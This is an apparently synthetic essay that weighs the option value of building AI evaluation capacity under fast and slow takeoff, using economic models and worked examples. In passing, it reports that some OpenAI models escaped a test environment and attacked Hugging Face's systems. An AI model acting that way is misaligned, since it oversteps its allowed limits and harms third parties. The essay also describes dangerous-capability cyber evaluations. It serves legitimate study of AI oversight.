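# The option-value case for building AI evaluation capacity regardless of takeoff speed

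## Evaluation capacity, takeoff speed and warning time

Evaluation capacity is the standing ability to test advanced AI models and interpret the results. It consists of institutions, skilled people, access to models, and testing methods. Governments, AI developers and a handful of independent organisations have been building it since about 2023, largely in the hope that a test will reveal a dangerous ability before it does any damage. If AI improves slowly, a worrying result leaves months or years to respond, but if it improves very fast, the damage may come before officials have finished interpreting the result.

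According to the option-value case, evaluation capacity is worth building regardless of takeoff speed. Option value is the value of being able to choose later, with more knowledge, instead of committing now. On this view, a government that can test models has choices, such as delaying a release, that it would otherwise lack.

### A capability evaluation, from task to decision

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially things that could cause serious harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to work backwards from a decision. The designer asks who will use the result and for what, then describes who might do damage with the model's help, then identifies the ability that damage depends on. Finally, the designer sets a threshold, the level at which the ability counts as dangerous. Experts should agree on the threshold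 while they design the test, because disagreement about it does far more harm once there is a score.

The case of Astra, a model that OpenAI developed in the summer of 2026, covers every step from task to decision. OpenAI's internal rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

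One of the tasks was ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working break-ins. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%. That score may partly reflect memory, since descriptions of the flaws could have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser, and it built a chain of exploits that started with an opened web page and ended with the ability to run commands on the host computer. These expert sessions mattered more than the perfect score, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems and ExploitBench covers known ones.

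On 7 August, after a few days of results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model two days later with added safeguards and a plan to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

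OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both Astra's test results and an incident that summer, in which other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A two-week pause in some training followed the incident. An evaluation contributed to the decision to slow down, but it would be too much to say that a score alone stopped a training run.

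Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising when the budget ran out, and AISI expected it to keep rising with a larger one. The 22-step average is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and a tenth of the budget would have produced a lower score.

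Safeguards can hide ability in the same way, since a model's refusal to do a task doesn't show whether it could. AISI tested models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

### What the capacity consists of

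Zero Energy drew on every part of evaluation capacity. An institution with a standing duty to test had the expertise to build a realistic network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. Its method was to use a network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI tested the new model on it from 10 to 13 November. An institution that only began building in November could not have run the test that month.

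Three testers recur throughout the debate:

- AISI, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and AISI puts its technical staff at over 100.
- CAISSI, in full the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US government's testing centre, which makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security (it was CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026, and the US AI Safety Institute before that).
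- METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit third-party evaluator, meaning that it is neither a developer nor part of a government, and it studies what AI systems can do in order to inform the public about the risks.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Here, a slow takeoff means one that lasts a year or more, which is long enough for institutions to notice, decide and act. A fast takeoff lasts days to a few months, which is too short for test results to change important decisions in time. Some possible takeoffs fall between these, and their outcomes will depend a good deal on how quickly the people in charge can decide.

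Informed people disagree about takeoff speed mainly because they disagree about what happens when AI does AI research. Better models could speed up the work that produces the next models, which would then speed it up further. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a worst case in which leaps like the one Claude Mythos brought in hacking ability arrive weekly or daily. It also takes seriously the possibility that fully automating AI research would only sustain the current trend. Data could run short, or skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

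METR spent months studying Anthropic's non-public data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speedup from growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew the fast-takeoff conclusion that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

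A second set of data came from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Both findings have less dramatic explanations. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough at coding to explain that doubling. Anthropic's came about a year later, so it may reflect the same technique, adopted later. For the loss data, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026)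 proposed that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Loss also covers only the first stage of training and, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. IFP notes that the research group Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking as of August 2026.

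The dispute is hard to settle because a one-off improvement and the start of a compounding one both first appear as a single bend in a curve. A second bend at the same company, without a new training technique to explain it, would be strong evidence for compounding, and a return to a straight line would be evidence against it. Outsiders cannot learn much more from the underlying evidence either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

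The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) described a slowdown, a continuation and a dramatic acceleration in AI progress as all plausible by 2030. Findings since then make a slowdown look less likely, but they do not show that a takeoff would last only weeks, because even a doubled pace is far slower than that would require.

### Warning time

Warning time is the time between a test result that reveals a danger and the harm itself. Whether it is long enough depends on how long people need to decide. If a test reveals a danger on day 0 and the responsible authority needs 60 days to reach a decision, any harm before day 60 will precede that decision.

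| | Harm on day 300 | Harm on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 300 days | 20 days |
| Decision | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Result | 240 days left to carry the decision out | The decision comes 40 days after the harm |

The test's accuracy and the time needed to decide are the same in both columns. Only the speed of events differs, and the warning is very valuable when events move slowly but almost worthless when they move fast.

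Some real decisions take less than 60 days. OpenAI tightened security around Astra within a day of its first alarming conclusion, but needed about four weeks to prepare the safeguards for release. If a harm had occurred on day 20, only the emergency measures would have been in place in time.

Real warning times also vary, and one can be estimated from the lag between the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If testers find a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model at its release, and its safeguards hold, defenders have about four to seven months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That is enough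 time for a 60-day decision, though the margin is shrinking.

Warning time also begins only when someone has an evaluation result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models that Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A delay of that length would be a minor problem in a slow takeoff, but it could last as long as an entire fast one.

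Testing can still be useful if takeoff is fast, because evaluation capacity does more than produce warnings. A warning is one result about one model, and it loses its value when it comes too late, but the same people and tools can do other work. In the weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's testers were also checking whether its safeguards held. They found that the model refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Figures like these help a company decide which protections to rely on, whether or not it has had months of notice. The case for building the capacity therefore depends on whether everything it can do, including warnings, is worth the cost when nobody knows how fast takeoff will be.

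### Two readings of "regardless of takeoff speed"

People who call evaluation capacity worth building "regardless of takeoff speed" may mean that it is worth its cost on average, weighting each possible speed by its likelihood. Or they may mean that it is worth its cost at every possible speed, so that even someone certain of a fast takeoff should fund it.

Leaving intermediate speeds aside, let *C* be the cost of the capacity, *S* its value in a slow takeoff, *F* its value in a fast one, and *p* the probability that takeoff is fast. The average reading requires that

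(1 − *p*) × *S* + *p* × *F* > *C*

while the every-speed reading requires both *S* > *C* and *F* > *C*. Suppose the capacity is worth nothing in a fast takeoff, and that a fast takeoff has a probability of 80%. The average reading can still be true, provided that the capacity is worth more than five times its cost in a slow takeoff. The every-speed reading is false, however large *S* may be.

A low-regret measure is one that costs little, or has other benefits, if the risk it prepares for never arrives. Neither reading makes that claim about evaluation capacity. IFP applies a similar test to its policy proposals on automated AI research, asking that they cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely. That test protects against preparing for something that doesn't happen, while the every-speed reading concerns a danger that arrives too quickly.

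A government that is unsure about takeoff speed needs only the average reading to justify the expense. Persuading someone who accepts Cotra's extrapolation would require the every-speed reading, which is much harder to defend. A fast takeoff is by definition too short for test results to change important decisions in time. A defender of the every-speed reading therefore cannot count the benefit that most testing programmes exist to provide, and has to show that the remaining benefits alone cover the cost.

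## Option value and how to calculate it

Both readings depend on what evaluation capacity would be worth in a slow takeoff and in a fast one. Much of that worth is option value, since a test result helps mainly while a decision is still open. Economists have studied option value since the 1960s, first for hospitals and wilderness and later for factories. They worked out how to calculate it and found that it often favours waiting, which complicates any argument for building early.

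### Hospitals, wilderness and corn

The idea goes back to Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964), which deals with services that people use rarely and unpredictably, such as hospitals, national parks and city transport. Most people in a town will not need its hospital this year, but they would pay something to know that it is there. The hospital has no way to collect that money, so it may close even though the town would be better off keeping it, and reopening it later may be very expensive or impossible. Weisbrod argued that in such cases a subsidy can benefit society even if users' fees do not cover the costs. A testing institute resembles the hospital in that a government may need it only occasionally and may struggle to rebuild it once the staff have left.

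Zeckhauser disagreed with Weisbrod in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*. Zeckhauser argued that if the hospital could charge each patient what treatment was worth to them, nobody would gain from having it available, and the option value would be zero. Zeckhauser also thought Weisbrod's approach neglected how such services spread risk. Economists who developed Weisbrod's version tied option value to risk aversion, the willingness to pay for certainty. According to *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), they eventually agreed that option value could be positive or negative.

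Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced a second version, which does not depend on risk aversion, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a planner can develop a piece of wilderness now, later or never, and research may show how valuable the wilderness is. A planner who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving it will undervalue preservation, because the planner can develop the land later but cannot undo development. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. Henry (1974) developed the same idea independently in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Many later writers dropped the "quasi", and option value here means this second version.

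For a choice between two later actions, A and B, the formula is

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth and then picks the better action. The second is the result for someone who has to pick the action that looks better on average. The first can never be smaller than the second, so option value is never negative.

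Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which nobody can recall once they are public. Publishing is worth 10 if the model is harmless and −30 if it is dangerous, keeping the weights private is worth 0, and the chance of danger is 20%. If the developer can't test the model, it will publish, because the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is better than 0. If it can test first, it will publish only if the model is harmless, for an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The option value is the difference between the two averages, 8 − 2 = 6.

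Those 6 units depend on uncertainty, irreversibility and later learning. If everyone already knew that the model was harmless, testing would reveal nothing new. If the developer could recall the weights before they did damage, it could publish first and correct a mistake afterwards. And if no test could tell a harmless model from a dangerous one, waiting would achieve nothing. Evaluation capacity lets the developer learn whether the model is dangerous, but it cannot make a release reversible, and in a fast takeoff the learning may come after the decision.

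Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, calculated option value for a case with partly real numbers. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to develop a perennial crop, which would be impossible if the land were developed. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preservation would bring any benefit, up to a maximum of $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that development would, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, but the option value of holding off was still $0.328 billion. Immediate development made sense only if its benefits in the first period exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

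### Information, insurance and low regret

The value of information is what better knowledge adds to a decision, assuming people choose as well as they can both with and without it. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann showed that option value differs because it measures what the knowledge adds for someone who has kept the choice open, even if keeping it open was a mistake.

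Suppose publishing the weights immediately brings an extra 7, perhaps because a competitor is about to publish a similar model. Publishing now is worth 9 on average and waiting for the test is worth 8, so the developer publishes. The option value of waiting is still 6, but the value of the information is zero because the developer publishes before receiving it. Fisher and Hanemann proved that, for all-or-nothing choices, option value is at least as large as the value of information. An analyst could therefore correctly calculate a high option value for testing in an industry where competition leads every developer to release without waiting for the results.

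Unlike both, insurance pays out after a loss and does nothing to prevent one, and people buy it because they dislike risk. The developer in the example gains 6 even though it cares only about averages. A testing institute has nothing to pay out after a disaster, so its value has to come beforehand, when someone exercises the option by using the capacity to make or change a decision.

An option is not necessarily a low-regret measure either. Suppose testing the model costs 3. In four cases out of five, the model turns out to be harmless, the developer publishes it as it would have without the test, and the 3 looks wasted. Buying the test was still right, because it was worth 6 on average. Anyone who defends evaluation capacity as an option should therefore expect it to look like a waste of money much of the time, while defending it as a low-regret measure requires showing that it is cheap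 or has other uses.

### The option to wait

In the examples so far, the irreversible step has been developing land or publishing weights. Spending money on a testing institute is also hard to reverse, so the same reasoning applies.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied the idea to firms. Business schools taught managers to invest whenever a project's expected benefits exceed its costs, after adjusting for money being worth more now than later. That rule is correct if a firm can undo the investment, or if it has to invest now or never, but most investments can be delayed and can't be undone. A firm that can delay holds something like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. When the firm invests, it gives up the chance to wait for better information, and it should count that loss as part of the cost. In simulations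 by McDonald and Siegel, the loss was sometimes large enough that it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) showed that Arrow and Fisher's option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's, although Fisher had argued that the two were formally equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's is the value that learning adds for someone who postpones investing. Dixit and Pindyck's is the gain from being able to invest now or later, with learning, rather than now or never. When investing immediately is best, this gain is zero, but Arrow and Fisher's value may still be positive. Under Traeger's decision rule, investing now is best only if its net value exceeds the full value of waiting, which is the value of learning plus whatever the investor would gain from investing later without having learned anything.

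Money spent on evaluation capacity is hard to recover. Dixit and Pindyck's *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (1995) treats spending on hiring, training and industry-specific equipment as partly irreversible. Much of a testing institute's budget goes to specialists and to test environments that few others would buy. A government that isn't sure it needs the institute therefore has a reason to wait.

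The same article gives a reason to hurry. Uncertainty tends to delay investments that use up an option, such as building a factory, but it can speed up investments that create options or reveal information, such as research. Research that loses money on its own may still be worth paying for, because the results will let a firm decide later whether to go into production. Evaluation capacity belongs in both categories, because building it uses up the option to spend the money differently but creates options for responding to a dangerous model.

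Climate policy involves a similar conflict. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that waiting for better climate science avoids sunk costs but allows irreversible warming. Acting and waiting both have irreversible consequences, so irreversibility alone does not determine which is better.

Folta and O'Brien (2002), in *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options*, studied the conflict in firms that were thinking of entering a new industry. In their model, a firm that expects to at least break even should enter now if

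CF + (α − 1) × G − D ≥ 0

Here CF is the cash the firm would lose by waiting, G is the value of being able to expand later, and D is the value of being able to defer. The multiplier α is the advantage of arriving early. If latecomers can expand just as well, α equals 1 and G drops out of the formula. Greater uncertainty raises both G and D, so theory alone cannot predict its overall effect. Folta and O'Brien examined more than 11,000 entries between 1981 and 1999 and found that the effect of uncertainty varied with its level. They also point out that G has no ceiling, while D cannot exceed the irreversible cost of entry, which is the most a firm can save by deferring.

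For evaluation capacity, α depends on how much worse an institute would be if its builders started late. The case for building something is stronger if only building can produce the missing knowledge. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes this kind of knowledge from knowledge that arrives whether or not anyone builds. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without cutting it down, but somebody has to drill to find out how much oil lies off the California coast.

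A government will learn something about the speed of takeoff even without a testing institute, which favours waiting. Testers can still help with this, as METR did when it estimated the acceleration at Anthropic from the company's private data. But people learn how to test advanced models, and where the tests go wrong, mostly by testing, which favours an early start.

An early start need not be large. Fisher and Hanemann stress that much depends on how quickly the returns to building diminish, and a few exploratory wells may reveal most of what a full oil field would. Hanemann also warned that some results for all-or-nothing choices need changing when people can choose how much to build. If a team of twenty would learn most of what a team of two hundred would, a government could start with twenty and decide about the rest later. In *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, Abel, Dixit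 and colleagues (1996) found that being able to sell an investment later generally strengthens the incentive to make it, whereas being able to expand it later weakens that incentive. Short leases and rented computers would therefore strengthen the case for building now.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and the units are arbitrary. A government is deciding whether to build evaluation capacity now. It believes takeoff will be either slow or fast, with a 0.6 chance of fast. False reassurance is more confidence in a model's safety than the test evidence supports. The example assumes that false reassurance does more damage in a fast takeoff, because people have less time to notice the mistake.

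| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain from the capacity | 100 | 8 |
| Cost of the capacity | −10 | −10 |
| Loss from false reassurance | −5 | −15 |
| Net result | +85 | −17 |

The gain of 100 includes the option value of being able to delay or restrict dangerous models. The gain of 8 is what remains when warnings come too late to change important decisions. On average, building now is worth

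0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × (−17) = 34 − 10.2 = +23.8

The capacity is therefore worth building if "regardless of takeoff speed" means on average across takeoff speeds, but not if it means at every speed, because a government certain of a fast takeoff would lose 17. Even if false reassurance were eliminated, that government's gain of 8 would not cover the cost of 10.

If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the average is 85 × (1 − *p*) − 17 × *p*, which falls as *p* rises and reaches zero when *p* is about 0.83. Someone who puts the probability at 80% should still build, though the expected benefit is only 3.4, while someone who puts it at 90% should not if the only alternative is never to build.

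#### Waiting to see how fast takeoff is

The comparison so far has been between building now and never building, which is the now-or-never assumption that Dixit and Pindyck criticised. Suppose instead that the government can wait until it knows the speed and then build only if takeoff is slow. It pays nothing in a fast takeoff. In a slow one it pays the same cost and suffers the same false reassurance, but it may have missed part of the gain. If late building captures *L* of the original 100, waiting is worth

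0.4 × (*L* − 15)

This exceeds 23.8 when *L* is more than 74.5. So waiting wins if late building still captures more than about 75 of the 100.

If the government could start late and lose nothing, waiting would be worth 34, which is 10.2 more than building now. It can't gain more than 10.2 by waiting, because the gain comes entirely from avoiding the loss in a fast takeoff. If late building captured only 60, waiting would be worth 18. The option to wait would still have value, but by Traeger's rule the government should give it up, because building now is worth more. If a late start would capture nothing, a government that had waited would do best not to build at all, and it would have forgone the 23.8 that building now is worth.

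A government has more reason to wait if it thinks a fast takeoff is likely, because in this example the capacity is a net loss in a fast takeoff and building early helps only in a slow one. If the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.3, building late would have to capture about 93 of the 100 for waiting to be the better choice. If the probability is 0.8, it would have to capture only 32.

The calculation overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the government learns the takeoff speed at a definite moment and gets it right. In practice the evidence is ambiguous. METR's estimate of a doubled pace had at least two plausible explanations, and a government that waited for agreement on which was right might use up part of a slow takeoff before it started to build. Building also takes time, and even AISI, already well established, needed five months for one simulated network.

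#### When nobody acts on the results

The gain of 100 also assumes that people act on what the tests show. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that they do so in a slow takeoff. The gain falls from 100 to 30, the net result in a slow takeoff falls from 85 to 15, and the average becomes

0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × (−17) = 6 − 10.2 = −4.2

Building now is then worse than doing nothing. This assumes that the loss from false reassurance stays at 5, because officials who ignore an alarming result may still welcome a comforting one. With the other numbers unchanged, building now is worthwhile only if the chance that officials act exceeds about 40%.

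Waiting may still make sense. If building late loses nothing, waiting for a slow takeoff is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6. Waiting is still better than never building as long as building late captures more than half of the original gain. A pessimist about governments might therefore oppose building an institute today but support building one once a slow takeoff is clearly under way.

#### The inputs that matter most

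The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held at their original values, for building now to be no better than never building.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the average reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast takeoff | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Chance that people act on results in a slow takeoff | 1 | 0.41 |
| Gain in a slow takeoff | 100 | 40.5 |
| Cost, at either speed | 10 | 33.8 |
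| Loss from false reassurance, slow takeoff | 5 | 64.5 |
| Loss from false reassurance, fast takeoff | 15 | 54.7 |
| Gain in a fast takeoff | 8 | None (the average is +19 even if the gain is 0) |

The most important inputs are the chance of a fast takeoff, the size of the gain in a slow one, and the chance that people act on the results. Whether to build now or later also depends heavily on how much of the gain a late start would capture. The cost matters less, since doubling it would still leave an average of +13.8. The gain in a fast takeoff hardly affects the average reading, but the every-speed reading would hold only if that gain exceeded 25, enough to cover the cost and the false reassurance.

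Nobody has measured any of these inputs for evaluation capacity. Even in environmental economics, where researchers have worked on the problem for decades, the OECD found few estimates of option value. One study of tropical forests in Costa Rica concluded that uncertainty did justify more conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary value of the forests right. Similarly, in the example, waiting could improve the average by at most 10.2, while an error in the basic gain could change it by much more.

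Some of the inputs are easier to investigate than others. There are records of how long institutes took to build and, less completely, of what developers and governments did after seeing test results. The chance of a fast takeoff is a matter of judgement, and the gain in a slow one is harder to measure because it depends partly on disasters that never happen.

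## The argument for building early, premise by premise

Proponents of building early mostly argue without numbers, citing how much is at stake and how long institutions take to build. The fullest case is *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. The paper advises governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while rapidly building the ability to regulate well later.

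### Radical optionality

Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
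4. The institutions that could provide this oversight take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

In an earlier web version of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed only three assumptions. One was that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks, and none concerned how long institutions take to build. The later version drops the optimistic assumption, so pessimists can accept the argument, and adds one about building time. Without that addition, a government could accept the other assumptions and still put off building until it knew more.

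Winter and Bullock list evaluation alongside reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, better security for model weights, and hiring. They value government evaluation partly for the results and partly for the expertise that agencies gain by running tests and sharing the results securely. They would also subsidise third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. They want governments to hire more talent than current rules require, so that they have a reserve if a model suddenly turns out to threaten national security.

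The point about expertise is more useful to anyone worried about a fast takeoff. A result about one model loses its value once a better model replaces it, but the testers' skill carries over to the next model as long as their methods still work.

But Winter and Bullock claim that their measures will help regardless of when and how transformative AI arrives. This is not a claim about takeoff speed, because the date of a takeoff is separate from its length. A government might have ten years to prepare for a takeoff that lasts three weeks, or two years to prepare for one that lasts five years. The essay does discuss AI that speeds up its own development, but none of its assumptions is about the time between a test result and the harm.

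### The employees' letter and IFP's response

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, was mainly about speed. It was published on 28 July with 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

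The option to slow AI development differs from evaluation capacity because it would change the speed of takeoff itself. Governments and companies that had this option might slow a fast takeoff enough for test results to affect decisions, and they would need tests to know when to do it. As the signatories acknowledged, the tools for slowing development do not yet exist. Slowing down would depend heavily on verification technology, which would let companies or countries check that others were keeping an agreement. IFP reports that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it.

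IFP replied to the letter nine days later with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The reply divides the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. IFP found some empirical support for the first. The other two rest on qualitative arguments, which IFP could not rule out.

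It still recommended preparing, partly because the risks would be serious and partly because it feared a backlash. If AI causes disruption and officials have no considered plan, they may resort to crude measures such as broad bans on data centres. IFP proposed five criteria for choosing what to do in the near term. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
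- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

IFP thinks strengthening CAISSI is one of the measures that meet these criteria. IFP would place the centre's staff inside AI companies and give its leadership a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and it considers this autonomy more important than the centre's size. The criterion about cautious companies is probably the hardest for a voluntary testing programme to meet, because a reckless developer can decline testing and avoid the delays and embarrassing results that participating developers bear.

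Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled, but think the stakes make them worth funding anyway. IFP instead looks for low-regret measures, which would still be useful if progress stalled. A centre that tests models for hacking ability can meet IFP's standard today, because models like Astra already have that ability. A centre built to detect runaway AI research is harder to justify by that standard.

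IFP's version of pacing would also need evaluation. Experts would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Somebody would have to measure whether a company had crossed a threshold, and do so quickly, because IFP expects that any acceleration could come with limited warning.

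### Five premises

Together, these proposals supply most of an argument for building evaluation capacity now, whatever the speed of takeoff:

1. Takeoff speed is uncertain.
2. Evaluation capacity takes a long time to build.
3. It keeps some value at every takeoff speed.
4. Somebody will use it to make or change decisions.
5. Its harmful side effects are small.

Uncertainty about takeoff speed supports only the average reading of "regardless", because a gain that comes only in a slow takeoff is no use to somebody certain of a fast one. Even on the average reading, uncertainty alone is not enough. A slow takeoff must also be likely enough to justify building the capacity, given how much the capacity would achieve if takeoff were slow.

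The long building time also supports the average reading, because it makes waiting riskier. It can support or weaken the every-speed reading, depending on when takeoff happens. If a fast takeoff is five years away and an institute takes three years to build, the government has to start soon. If the takeoff is one year away, as Cotra's extrapolation suggests, the institute will be unfinished when it is needed, and the government would do better to expand an existing tester.

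The average reading does not require evaluation capacity to have any value in a fast takeoff. The every-speed reading requires that value to exceed the cost and side effects combined, so the premise that there is "some value" is too weak to support it. The expertise that Winter and Bullock describe is a plausible source of such value, but they do not estimate how much it would be worth in a takeoff lasting a few weeks.

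Both readings depend on somebody using the capacity. Winter and Bullock come close to this premise when they assume that government oversight is inevitable, but a government can regulate an industry while ignoring its own testers. After Bullock (2026) restated the argument in the magazine AI Frontiers, a reader commented that the framing usefully separates building the capacity to act from deciding when to use it, and thought the decision would be harder.

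Side effects matter to both readings too, but more to the every-speed reading, because a fast takeoff leaves less benefit to outweigh them. Winter and Bullock think harm to innovation is the only side effect worth worrying about. They think their own measures would barely slow companies down, although LawAI concedes in its announcement of *Radical Optionality* (2026) that some other safety measures do harm innovation. A test can also do harm without slowing anybody down, for example by persuading a government that a dangerous model is safe.

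### The 95% argument

The proposal is "radical" because of the amount of money involved. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost any amount of money, effort and political goodwill to keep their options open. If AI may change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a slight improvement in how the change goes would be worth more than any realistic budget. They conclude that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting money would still justify its cost a thousand times over, because of the 5% chance that it helps.

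A measure that costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of success breaks even in expectation if success is worth $2 billion, and returns a thousand times its cost if success is worth $2 trillion. $2 trillion is not outlandish for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But the thousandfold return requires a 5% chance of a $2 trillion impact, and Winter and Bullock speak only of a 5% chance of "some positive impact", which could be very small. They give no estimate of how much a testing institute could contribute.

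If the argument worked, it would also support the every-speed reading. Someone certain of a fast takeoff might still think evaluation capacity had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $2 trillion of damage. The expected benefit would be $2 billion, or twenty times the cost.

The same calculation justifies rival uses of the money. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies similar reasoning to keeping governments able to restrain AI development at all. Barnett argues that they could lose this ability as AI hardware spreads, as algorithms improve, or when somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model, and that nobody may notice when the point of no return has passed. The measures Barnett recommends would be relatively cheap today. The 95% argument supports these measures, verification technology and pandemic defences as strongly as it supports evaluation capacity.

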